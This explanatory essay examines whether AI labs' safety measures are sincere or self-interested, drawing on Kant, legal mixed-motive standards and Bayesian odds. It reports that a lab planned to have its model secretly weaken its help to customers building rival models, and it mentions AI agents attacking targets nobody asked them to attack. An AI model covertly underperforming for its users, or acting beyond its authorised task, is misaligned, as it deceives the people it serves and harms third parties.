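# Mixed Motives and the Untestable Cynical Reading of AI Labs' Safety Conduct

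## What is the cynical reading of AI labs' safety conduct?

Companies that build advanced AI sometimes take safety measures, which are steps they say are meant to reduce harm from AI, such as delaying a model, restricting who may use it, or backing laws that would bind them. Many of these measures can also bring a company private benefits: revenue, reputation, recruits, favourable rules or weaker rivals. The cynical reading is that self-interest alone explains the measures and that the talk of safety is a cover.

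Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took one such step in June 2026 when it released a model called Fable 5. Anthropic would deliberately weaken the help Fable gave customers who used it to develop their own frontier language models, without telling them. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with fewer safeguards, in an explanation that the technology analyst Ben Thompson reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. It added that its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

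Thompson had described two ways of seeing the company's conduct in his newsletter on 10 June, in a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece. A business analyst like himself saw "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision to cut off would-be competitors", while Anthropic's employees and admirers saw "a regrettable but understandable safety decision" that would leave responsible people in charge of the most powerful AI. Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy. Fable would pass such requests to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user. The change does little to show which reading is right, since a company worried about either catastrophe or rivals could prefer a visible limit to a row about a hidden one.

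Anthropic is one of a handful of frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought their colleagues paid too little attention to safety. By September 2026, Anthropic was a $965 billion company preparing to sell shares to the public.

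There are three competing accounts of why a lab takes a safety measure. On the sincere account, the lab would have taken it out of concern about harm even without any private benefit. On the strategic account, the lab took it for private benefit and would not have taken it otherwise. On a mixed account, both motives played a part, and anyone who proposes this has to say how much each contributed, because "a bit of both" fits nearly any company. The sincere and strategic accounts are claims about what the lab would have done in a situation that never arose. In the case of Fable, the sincere account is that Anthropic would have weakened the model for other developers even if those developers could never have taken a customer from it. The strategic account is that Anthropic would not have weakened the model if it had no rivals to hold back.

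### Who holds it, and what they say the labs gain

People who agree on little else hold some version of the cynical reading.

Opponents of AI regulation allege regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to suit itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew this accusation in October 2025 with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), in which he compared AI systems to creatures in a dark bedroom and said he was "deeply afraid". He urged the public to force companies like his own to publish data on jobs, child safety and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In the same post, which Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*,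 Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the quarrel appears to go back to SB 53, a California law that requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support the bill. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". Clark said he would have preferred a single federal standard and that Anthropic had backed a state law only because Congress had produced nothing. He argued that simple rules with thresholds would protect startups.

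Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, described the alleged mechanism, in which fear of AI leads the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, and startups and open-source developers drop out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company tries hard to write proposals that slow down frontier labs and favour smaller competitors. He noted that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending.

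That is a decent answer about startups, and anybody can check it against the text of the bills. It is a weaker answer to Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning. In The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he says companies like Anthropic use questionable studies to frighten people into rules against open models, which anyone can download and run. An exemption for small firms does not help a large company that gives its models away. On this point Amodei said only that he favoured rules that would "leave room" for open models while dealing with their risks.

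Nearly everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Sacks is an investor, and LeCun was working for Meta, a rival of Anthropic. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture firm that he said had invested in the company (Fortune, 2025).

Critics within the technology industry more often allege that the labs' talk of danger is marketing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an essay against all such cynical stories, paraphrases the supposed pitch as "an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for your office." Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, Anthropic's marketing department. Thompson admitted in Stratechery to some sympathy with such critics, and the timing of Anthropic's releases explains why. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld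 a model called Mythos as too dangerous for the public, and two months later it began selling Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails. In another variant, the labs talk about extinction so that newspapers will give less coverage to plagiarism and water use.

Ziyauddin (2026) reported that LeCun dismissed the alarm over Mythos as "BS from self-delusion". This famous jibe at Anthropic is not an example of the cynical reading, because people who delude themselves are wrong, perhaps badly, but sincere.

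Some advocates of AI safety make a third complaint, that safety work gives the labs cover to race towards the systems they warn about. The commentator Liron Shapira calls this "tractability washing". When a company known for its caution builds powerful AI, the danger looks manageable and others feel free to build it too. Shapira nonetheless agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried. Albergotti (2025), who reported Shapira's remarks in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, goes further and judges that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

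Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post that drew 159 million views. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote; both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend), replied in public that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as Newton reported. So the safety advocates mostly accept that the labs' fear is real and accuse them of acting contrary to it. They are cynical about the labs' safety measures, which they think serve to win the labs permission to carry on. The measures may also help the labs recruit. Newton observes that the sense of doom draws talented people to Anthropic and sometimes drives them away again.

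### What each camp should expect next

These critics cannot all be right about the labs' future behaviour. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Critics who think the labs use safety talk as cover for racing should expect them to oppose or weaken the bill. Those who suspect regulatory capture should expect the labs to welcome demanding rules, as long as rivals would find those rules harder to meet. Those who think the warnings are only advertising should expect them to cluster around product launches, and should expect the labs to put little money or effort into legislation that doesn't help sell subscriptions.

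The camps also contradict one another about whether warnings benefit the labs. According to Kahn, Gavin Baker, an investor who criticised Anthropic on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and increased opposition to data centres. If Baker is right, the warnings are bad for business, at least for the industry as a whole. They could still help the one company that customers regard as careful, but a critic who argues this has to show that customers do see the company that way and buy from it for that reason.

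Thompson made specific predictions in Stratechery. He expected Anthropic to restrict the interface that other companies use to build on its models, while selling the same abilities through its own products. He also suspected that, if customers accepted its new policy of storing their data for 30 days, Anthropic would eventually train on that data, which it had said it would not do. He expected the company to cite safety as the reason for restricting the interface, and could imagine it doing the same for the training. Later events can count against forecasts like these, but not against the bare claim that Anthropic is out for itself. A critic therefore has to say which version of the cynical reading they mean before a lab's next move can be evidence for or against it.

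### From GPT-2 to the "frontier" essay

The accusation is older than Anthropic. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives the reason as "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the response from academics in the field a day later as largely negative, with a claim circulating that OpenAI was withholding the model only to generate hype. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a widely used programming library for deep learning, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt.

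Ryan Lowe set out the theory in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). According to the theory, OpenAI knew that news outlets would cover the research more if they could tell a story about dangerous AI, and it had given journalists access to the model. The coverage would raise the lab's profile and the perceived value of its safety work. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, so the alleged gain was in reputation rather than sales. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that people who worked on AI policy mostly liked the same decision because they wanted norms for publishing research that others could misuse, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

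Clark was at OpenAI then. He later wrote, in a retrospective that Willison (2024) highlighted in *GPT-2 five years later*, that a person can be right about what is coming and still be unlikely to time it correctly. Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. OpenAI's forecast looks poor in hindsight, but the price of training a model in 2024 has no bearing on whether OpenAI believed the forecast in 2019.

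In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Labs in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He presented the plan as part of a "race to the top", Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier so that its safety practices press rivals to match them. He also said that critics had long responded to the company's advocacy by accusing it of hype and regulatory capture.

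The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within hours, and Trent remarked that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but does not want Anthropic or OpenAI to design it. The title of Albergotti (2026), *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, gives the commercial reading, though Albergotti had vouched for Amodei's sincerity less than a year earlier.

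OpenAI's warnings met similar doubts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just published an essay on the risks of AI that improves itself. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, urged readers to take OpenAI's warnings seriously. He also conceded that AI companies "can reasonably be accused of marketing, of blame-shifting, of regulatory capture".

Alexander replied in October that the cynics' stories are clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. He also links to a 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. This is strong evidence against the idea that the labs invented the fear to sell something.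 It is weaker evidence about the motives behind any single safety measure, because someone who has worried since 2013 can still choose precautions that suit his company.

### Sincerity, effectiveness and trust

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. Readers who think of him as the good AI executive see responsible leadership in it, while those who think he is a huckster see more hucksterism. Karpf himself believes that Amodei means what he says. He also thinks that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company will revise them if they get in its way, and that the public should not leave the industry to regulate itself. These opinions are compatible because whether a lab is sincere is a separate question from whether anyone should trust it with power, and the cynical reading concerns only sincerity.

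Whether a measure works is a separate question, and Karpf's case against the embedded evaluators hardly mentions motive. He argues that supervisors inside banks have power because the government puts them there and can impose fines. Evaluators work in a lab's offices by invitation, for perhaps a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, and he expects them to apply for jobs there sooner or later. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. If he is right, the scheme will fail whether or not the lab's chief executive is honest.

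Sincerity can even be a reason to trust a lab less. Thompson concluded in Stratechery that Anthropic's safety justifications persuade people because the company believes them; to Anthropic, "they aren't justifications". He both respects and fears that sincerity, since people who are sure of their own good intentions can excuse almost any decision, including those that are good for business.

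## Can a safety measure be both sincere and self-interested?

Thompson wrote that the limit on Fable could be seen as a business decision or a safety decision, but it could have been both. A lab can fear what other developers will build with its model and also dislike losing customers to them, and a single restriction addresses both concerns. Whether such a measure counts as sincere depends on how the two motives combined.

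### Four ways for two motives to combine

A hypothetical lab called Tarn plans to release a model in March. In February its testers find that the model can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's computers. Tarn postpones the release to June and says it needs the time to fix the problem. The delay should also earn Tarn more money, because it is short of chips and a March launch would bring constant outages, whereas new chips will have arrived by June.

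The delay may be overdetermined, which means that either the danger to hospitals or the chip shortage would have been enough to stop Tarn from releasing the model in March. If so, a critic can't establish the strategic account just by proving that Tarn would have delayed for the money anyway. That account also requires that Tarn would *not* have delayed without the money, which is false if the danger to hospitals was reason enough. An overdetermined delay is therefore consistent with the sincere account, even if the delay is profitable.

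The two motives may also be sufficient only together. Perhaps a delay would lose Tarn some impatient customers, and Tarn would accept that loss for the hospitals and the chips together but not for either alone. If either reason were missing, the model would come out in March. The critic can then truthfully say that Tarn would not have delayed without the private benefit. But it would not have delayed without the concern either, so the strategic account is still wrong and a mixed account is right. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask both what the lab would have done without the private benefit and what it would have done without the concern. People who argue about AI labs usually ask only one of these questions.

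Sometimes one motive produces a decision that another motive would have produced anyway. Suppose Tarn's board reads the hospital results on Monday and votes to delay. On Thursday the finance director, who hasn't heard about the vote, arrives with a memo on a chip shortage that would have led to the same delay. As in the overdetermined case, if you remove either motive, the other still leads Tarn to wait. But the history is different here. Without the chip shortage, Monday's meeting would have gone the same way, whereas without the hospital results the board would have had nothing to vote on until Thursday. Only evidence about how the decision was made, such as who proposed the delay and when, can show which motive led to it.

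Finally, one motive may determine which options are acceptable, and the other which of those the lab picks. Tarn might refuse on principle to release the model as it is, and consider three alternatives acceptable: wait until June, release it in March to vetted customers only, or release a weaker version. It picks June because of the chips. Had the chips arrived early, it would have chosen the vetted customers. The answer to "Would Tarn have delayed without the private benefit?" is then no, which sounds like the strategic account, although Tarn would never have released the unguarded model. The way to test this is to vary the profit from each option and see what Tarn chooses. If concern sets the limits, Tarn will move from one safe option to another but never to an unsafe one.

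A lab might also reverse the roles by considering only measures that leave its revenue intact, then conscientiously choosing the safest of those. Its concern for safety is real and affects what it does, but stops doing so once every safe option costs money. As long as some safe option is profitable, outsiders can't tell the two arrangements apart.

These tests say what each possibility amounts to. How probable each one is, given that a measure paid, is a further question.

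### Kant's shopkeeper

Philosophers have argued about this problem since Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who does not overcharge an inexperienced customer. As Simmons (1989) explains in *Kant on Moral Worth*, a shopkeeper who is honest because cheating is bad for business does the right thing, but Kant denies the act moral worth because the same motive could lead the shopkeeper to cheat after cornering the market. For Kant, an act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. Friedrich Schiller mocked this view by saying that someone who enjoys helping his friends would have to learn to despise them before his help could count as virtue.

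According to Nicol (2000), in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*, Kant's *Groundwork* does not deal with a shopkeeper who is honest out of both duty and self-interest, when either motive would have been enough alone. In 1979, Richard Henson proposed a way to judge this case, using two standards that he found in Kant and named after military documents. A "battle citation" goes only to people who do their duty when their other motives are against it or indifferent. A "fitness report" gives credit whenever the motive of duty was present and would have been enough, even if other motives would have been enough too. By this second standard, the shopkeeper deserves credit, and so does Tarn if each of its motives would have been enough to cause the delay.

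Barbara Herman objected in 1981 that "would have sufficed" can mean two things. It may mean that duty is enough as long as no other motive opposes it, in which case the shopkeeper is honest partly by luck, because honesty happens to be profitable today. Or it may mean that duty would win even against profit, in which case the fitness report requires as strong a motive of duty as the battle citation. Herman wanted the right act to follow from the person's concern for duty rather than from coincidence. She also thought that an act done from duty keeps its worth even if the same person would have failed in other circumstances. She therefore looked at the motive on which the person actually acted. Other inclinations may be present so long as the person doesn't treat them as reasons for the act.

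On Herman's view, Tarn's delay earns full credit if Tarn acted only on the danger to hospitals, even if everyone there knew about the chip shortage. If the shortage was among its reasons, the delay earns none. Nicol thinks this is too harsh, because it leaves a great many decent acts without moral worth. Ferguson, in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, reports Noa Latham's objection that the view may not even make sense, because nobody can hold several motives for an act and be moved by only one of them. This objection is serious for a single mind but less so for a company, whose minutes may show which argument the board had heard when it voted.

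Simmons thinks that Henson and Herman are both wrong to treat duty as a force that competes with other motives. On his reading, Kant cares about which motive a person makes conditional on the other. A shopkeeper's sense of duty could be strong enough to keep her honest in a competitive market even without the profit motive, while she still lives by the rule "I shall always act honestly, except when the profit motive says not to." She would deserve no credit, however strong her sense of duty. A lab that considers only the safety measures it can afford follows the same kind of rule.

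Most of this dispute is about moral credit, and someone who only wants to know why Tarn delayed can ignore it. Henson and Herman could agree on every fact about the shopkeeper, including what she would do in any other situation, and still disagree about whether to praise her. Credit can also come in degrees. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, criticizes a popular theory of moral worth for failing to capture how much moral worth an act has.

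Herman's point about luck does matter for explanation, though, because it suggests a harder test than taking the private benefit away, which is to turn the benefit into a loss. Suppose that Tarn has plenty of chips and a rival is about to sign Tarn's biggest customer. A lab that would delay when it had nothing to lose might not delay if that meant losing the contract. The sincere account requires only that concern would have produced the measure without any private benefit, so it can be true of a lab whose concern would give way at the first real loss. Calling a lab sincere is therefore weaker praise than it sounds, and anyone who does so should say how large a loss they think its concern would survive.

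### What the law does with mixed motives

Courts have to rule on mixed motives even if the philosophical questions about them remain unsettled. Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, surveyed American law from employment to taxation. He counted over a thousand clearly definable motive standards, about a dozen with much to recommend them, and only four in common use. Each is a rule for when a suspect motive, such as prejudice or personal gain, should decide the case.

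Under a sole-motive standard, the suspect motive counts only if there was no other. Congress may not end convicts' social security benefits purely to punish them, but the law stands if Congress had even a small budgetary reason. Under a primary-motive standard, the suspect motive counts only if it was the stronger one. Courts apply this standard to company directors, whose decisions survive shareholders' challenges if the directors acted mainly out of loyalty to the company, even if they also had something to gain. Under a but-for standard, the suspect motive counts only if the act would not have happened without it. Under an any-motive standard, it counts if it was present at all. A company that runs both housing and drug treatment may pay agents to find tenants, but it commits a crime if it pays them even partly to find patients whose treatment Medicare funds.

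Verstein assigns rough numbers to motives. He sets the strength needed to produce an act at 1 and, for simplicity, adds the motives together. Suppose Tarn's concern for hospitals has a strength of 0.8 and its interest in the chips 0.6. Neither reaches 1, but together they make 1.4, so Tarn delays. If private benefit is the suspect motive, Tarn passes two of the standards and fails the other two, though its motives are the same under all four. It passes the sole-motive standard because concern was present, and the primary-motive standard because 0.8 is more than 0.6. It fails the but-for standard because concern alone would have fallen short, and it also fails the any-motive standard.

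Now give Tarn stronger motives, 1.2 for the hospitals and 1.5 for the chips, so that the delay is overdetermined.

| Standard | Concern 0.8, private benefit 0.6 | Concern 1.2, private benefit 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sole motive | cleared | cleared |
| Primary motive | cleared | condemned |
| But-for motive | condemned | cleared |
| Any motive | condemned | condemned |

The two middle verdicts have swapped. In the second case private benefit was the stronger motive, but the delay did not depend on it. In other cases, a small motive can make the difference. So it makes no sense to place labs on a single line from sincere to cynical. Verstein makes the same complaint about earlier legal scholars, who ranked the tests from lenient to strict as though a motive that made the difference must also be a large one.

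Nobody can measure a concern as precisely as 0.8. Verstein later defended the idea of quantifying motives in a reply to a critic, and The Yale Law Journal summarises his position as requiring no particular theory of causation. The exact figures matter little for Tarn, because the argument depends only on how the two motives rank and whether each would have been enough alone.

Real verdicts can also depend on which standard applies. Verstein describes a boss who fires someone both for absenteeism and out of prejudice. The boss loses the lawsuit if the prejudice concerns race but wins if it concerns age or disability, because the law has policy reasons to treat some motives more severely than others. People who argue about AI labs rarely say which standard they are using, and they often switch. The cynical reading holds that self-interest alone explains a measure, which is a sole-motive claim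 and the hardest of the four to establish. The usual evidence for it is that the lab gained. A gain doesn't prove a motive, since people can profit from things they did for other reasons, and at best it supports an any-motive verdict. Similarly, a defender who shows that a founder really was worried has shown only that concern was one of the motives.

The but-for standard is the most useful one for deciding what produced a measure, and Verstein's *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (2018) finds that courts increasingly use it. The Supreme Court gave it a well-known form in *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977). According to the opinion, Doyle, an untenured teacher, had argued with cafeteria staff, sworn about students and made an obscene gesture at two girls. In February 1971 he also told a radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. About a month later, the superintendent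 recommended that the school board not rehire him. The written reasons cited both the gesture and the constitutionally protected call to the radio station.

The trial court ordered the board to take Doyle back because the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Under the trial court's approach, a board that was going to drop Doyle anyway would have had to keep him because he had made the call. Under the Supreme Court's test, the teacher must first show that protected speech was a motivating factor. The board must then show that it would more probably than not have made the same decision without that speech. MTSU's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* calls this the same-decision defence. The justices could not tell what the lower courts would have found under the new test, so they sent the case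 back.

The Court observed that protected conduct might simply make an employer more certain of a decision it would have reached anyway. Profit can do the same for a lab. If Tarn's board had already decided to wait and then learned that waiting was profitable, the news would have made the vote easier without changing the result. Under the Mt. Healthy procedure, a critic would first have to show that private benefit was among Tarn's reasons, and Tarn would then have to show that it would have delayed anyway. That seems fair for AI labs, because the lab has the minutes, emails and forecasts that could show what it would have done, and the critic usually doesn't. It is reasonable to ask a lab for these records if it wants the public to believe it is sincere.

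### Whose motive?

So far this section has treated Tarn as if it were a person with motives. Verstein warns that the difficulties "grow geometrically" when courts look for the motives of an organisation. Suppose that Tarn's board has five members and needs three votes to delay. Two vote for the delay purely because of the hospitals, two purely because of the chips, and one votes against, so the motion passes. If either the danger to hospitals or the chip shortage had been absent, the motion would have got only two votes and failed. The company therefore acted on two motives, neither sufficient alone, although no director had mixed motives. A critic who interviewed the two directors who cared about chips and a defender who interviewed the two who cared about hospitals would both hear honest testimony, but it would support opposite conclusions.

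Counting members' individual views can mislead in another way, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examine in *Group Agency* (2011). Imagine three directors who agree that Tarn should delay only if the model is dangerous and waiting would make it safer. One believes both things. Another thinks the model is dangerous but that waiting won't help. The third thinks waiting would help but that the model isn't dangerous. Each belief has a two-to-one majority, so if Tarn's rule is to vote on each belief separately and act on the results, it will delay for the sake of safety even though two of the three directors oppose the delay. List and Pettit conclude that a group can have a judgment of its own that most of its members reject. The members' views still determine that judgment, through the group's procedures.

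On this view, a company's motive depends on how it turns its members' opinions into decisions. Tarn's stated reason could be true even if most directors were privately indifferent to hospitals. Similarly, if most of a lab's researchers are very worried about extinction, that doesn't prove much about the lab's decisions unless those researchers can influence what the lab does.

Anthropic shows how much the people in one company can differ. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report written after the company went public in November, describes its growth from a group of researchers worried about AI safety to more than 5,000 employees. Even the founders had more than one motive for leaving OpenAI. Besides the worry about safety, several former employees mentioned distrust of OpenAI's leaders, and some said personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's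 chief executive, played a part.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Five people are a small sample, and those who have left may be gloomier than those who stayed. The claim is still plausible, because most of the early employees came from the AI safety community and a company of 5,000 also needs salespeople and accountants. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, Coxon among them, stood outside the headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and had sought to create a race to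 the top on safety.

Amodei seems to know that a company has to work to maintain shared motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, reports that Amodei spends up to 40% of his time on the company's culture. Some of Anthropic's investors have different priorities from his. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of reporting by The Information, a director proposed a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI, such as new drugs. Amodei refused on the spot and said that this time the stakes were more existential. One investor described him as more of a religious leader than a chief executive. During the World Cup, Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. The refusal is some evidence that Amodei and the director had different priorities, but it is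 weak evidence against the view that the warnings are marketing, because Anthropic used similarly dark themes in its own advertising.

When such people disagree, the company's voting rules determine whose motives count. *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites the company's prospectus as showing that Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, so outside shareholders can't outvote them if they stay united. *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026), also on 虎嗅网, reports that each founder sold about $280 million of shares the day after the listing, and cites an estimate that around 600 employees now hold more than $100 million each. With that much in shares, many of the people who might argue for a costly delay would pay for part of it themselves. It is harder to say whether the money changes what they believe about the danger,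 because people are good at believing what suits them.

Most employees have no vote on a release, but they can affect which options reach the people who do. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, after almost seven years at a philanthropic funder spent largely on research into the risks of advanced AI. That career is good evidence about his own motives, but it doesn't show why Anthropic wanted to hire him, which could be to make Claude safer, to make it more pleasant to use, or both. Inside a lab, sincere researchers may draw up a list of safeguards, and executives with a budget may choose the ones that also help the business. Everyone involved could then describe their own motives truthfully, even though the safeguards were proposed out of concern about risk and chosen for their benefit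 to the business.

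## If a safety measure pays, what does that say about motive?

A selfish lab has good reason to adopt a safety measure that makes money, and so does a lab that fears its own models. A lab's conduct is evidence about its motive only if one kind of lab was more likely than another to act that way.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest when written with odds:

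*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a claim with a 40% chance of being true has odds of 40 to 60, or two-thirds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 10 strongly supports the claim, evidence with a ratio of one-tenth counts equally strongly against it, and evidence with a ratio of 1 does neither.

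### A worked example

This example again uses the invented lab Tarn, and its numbers are invented too. Suppose an observer who knows Tarn's history, but none of its recent decisions, thinks there is a 40% chance that Tarn cares enough about harm to adopt safety measures even without any private benefit. Call a lab that cares this much "concerned" and any other lab "unconcerned". The second label is a little unfair, because the remaining 60% includes the possibility that Tarn has mixed motives, with real concern that isn't enough on its own to produce safety measures.

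Tarn now delays a model, and the delay earns it money. A concerned lab would have delayed because of the danger, and an unconcerned one because of the money. The delay was certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance that Tarn is concerned stays at 40%. It would also stay at 40% if each kind of lab took such measures only nine times in ten, because the update depends only on the ratio.

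Suppose instead that the delay loses money. Even a concerned lab may refuse to take a loss, so assume it accepts such a delay half the time. An unconcerned lab accepts it 5% of the time, perhaps because it has misjudged the cost. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.05, or 10. The odds rise from two-thirds to 6.7, and the chance that Tarn is concerned rises to about 87%.

Profit therefore removes evidence of sincerity, but it is not evidence of insincerity. A critic who hears of the profitable delay and concludes that Tarn only did it for the money has gone from 60% to certainty on no evidence, as has a defender who goes from 40% to certainty that Tarn put safety first. The critic's mistake is easy to make because a profitable measure is much less impressive than a costly one, and that difference can feel like a mark against the lab.

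None of this determines what probability a person should start with. A person who thinks there is only a 10% chance that Tarn is concerned can reasonably still think so after the profitable delay, as long as they don't give the profit as their reason. After a costly delay, the same person should move to about 53%, while the observer who began at 40% should move to 87%. They still disagree, but both have become more confident that Tarn is concerned.

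The jump to 87% also depends heavily on the guess that unconcerned labs almost never take costly measures. Some measures that look costly bring gains that are slow or hard for outsiders to see, such as goodwill among regulators. If an unconcerned lab would take the measure 25% of the time, the likelihood ratio drops to 2 and the chance rises only to 57%. It is therefore worth arguing about whether a measure really cost the lab anything, including when judging the costly measures that real labs took in 2026.

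### The argument from patterns

A cynic can grant all this and still reasonably reply that, although no single profitable measure proves anything, it is suspicious that *every* measure Tarn takes is profitable. As the economist Robin Hanson describes in *The Cynic's Conundrum*, a cynic can hold that low motives better explain people's behaviour overall, even when high motives dominate their conscious thoughts. Tarn's staff may sincerely worry about hospitals all day while the company never does anything that hurts its profits.

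The reply is sound because Tarn declined costly measures that it could have taken. Ten profitable measures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1, leave the chance at 40%. On the same invented numbers, a concerned lab declines a costly measure half the time and an unconcerned lab declines it 95% of the time. Each refusal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 divided by 0.95, or about 0.53, and the ratios multiply.

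| What Tarn does | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that Tarn is concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Takes any number of profitable measures | 1 | 40% |
| Takes one costly measure | 10 | 87% |
| Declines one costly measure | 0.53 | 26% |
| Declines two | 0.28 | 16% |
| Declines three | 0.15 | 9% |
| Declines four | 0.08 | 5% |

One refusal moves the estimate much less than one acceptance, because concerned labs often refuse too. But after four refusals in a row, there is only about a 5% chance that Tarn is concerned. If Tarn then took a costly measure, the chance would rise to about 34%.

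Anyone who would count a costly measure in Tarn's favour has to count a refusal against it. Before Tarn decides, the observer should expect it to take the costly measure 23% of the time, which is the average for the two kinds of lab, weighted by how likely each is. If the observer will move to 87% after an acceptance and to 26% after a refusal, the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is the 40% they started with. A defender who plans to move up after an acceptance and stay put after a refusal is planning to end up more confident on average before Tarn has decided anything.

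To argue from patterns, a critic needs specific measures that would have reduced harm, that Tarn had a real opportunity to take, and that it turned down because of the cost. A list of profits isn't enough. The critic also needs to report all such opportunities, including the ones Tarn took. Suppose there were twelve and the critic reports only that Tarn refused at least four. A concerned lab would refuse at least four out of twelve about 93% of the time, so this report should lower the probability that Tarn is concerned only from 40% to about 38%. Defenders can mislead in the same way. Over twelve opportunities, an unconcerned lab has a 46% chance of taking at least one costly measure by accident. If a defender reveals only that Tarn took at least one, the observer should raise the probability to 59%, not 87%.

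### When sincere labs look for profit

In practice, a concerned lab may be more likely than an unconcerned one to take a profitable safety measure, rather than equally likely as assumed so far. A concerned lab with investors to satisfy has good reason to look for profitable precautions, since it can afford more of them and keep them up for longer. An unconcerned lab looks for anything profitable, and only some of what it finds will relate to safety. Suppose a concerned lab has a 90% chance of finding and taking a profitable safety measure in a given year, and an unconcerned lab has a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so seeing such a measure is weak evidence of sincerity, raising the chance that the lab is concerned from 40% to 50%.

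A profitable safety measure can also be evidence that a lab is unconcerned. If unconcerned labs are more eager than concerned ones to take such measures, because they want the publicity, the 90% and 60% swap. The chance that the lab is concerned then falls to about 31%. A critic who wants to count a profitable measure against a lab can therefore try to show that an unconcerned lab would be especially likely to take it, for example because it greatly increases sales and does almost nothing for safety. But the evidence against the lab is then the measure's uselessness for safety, which the critic has to show separately from the profit.

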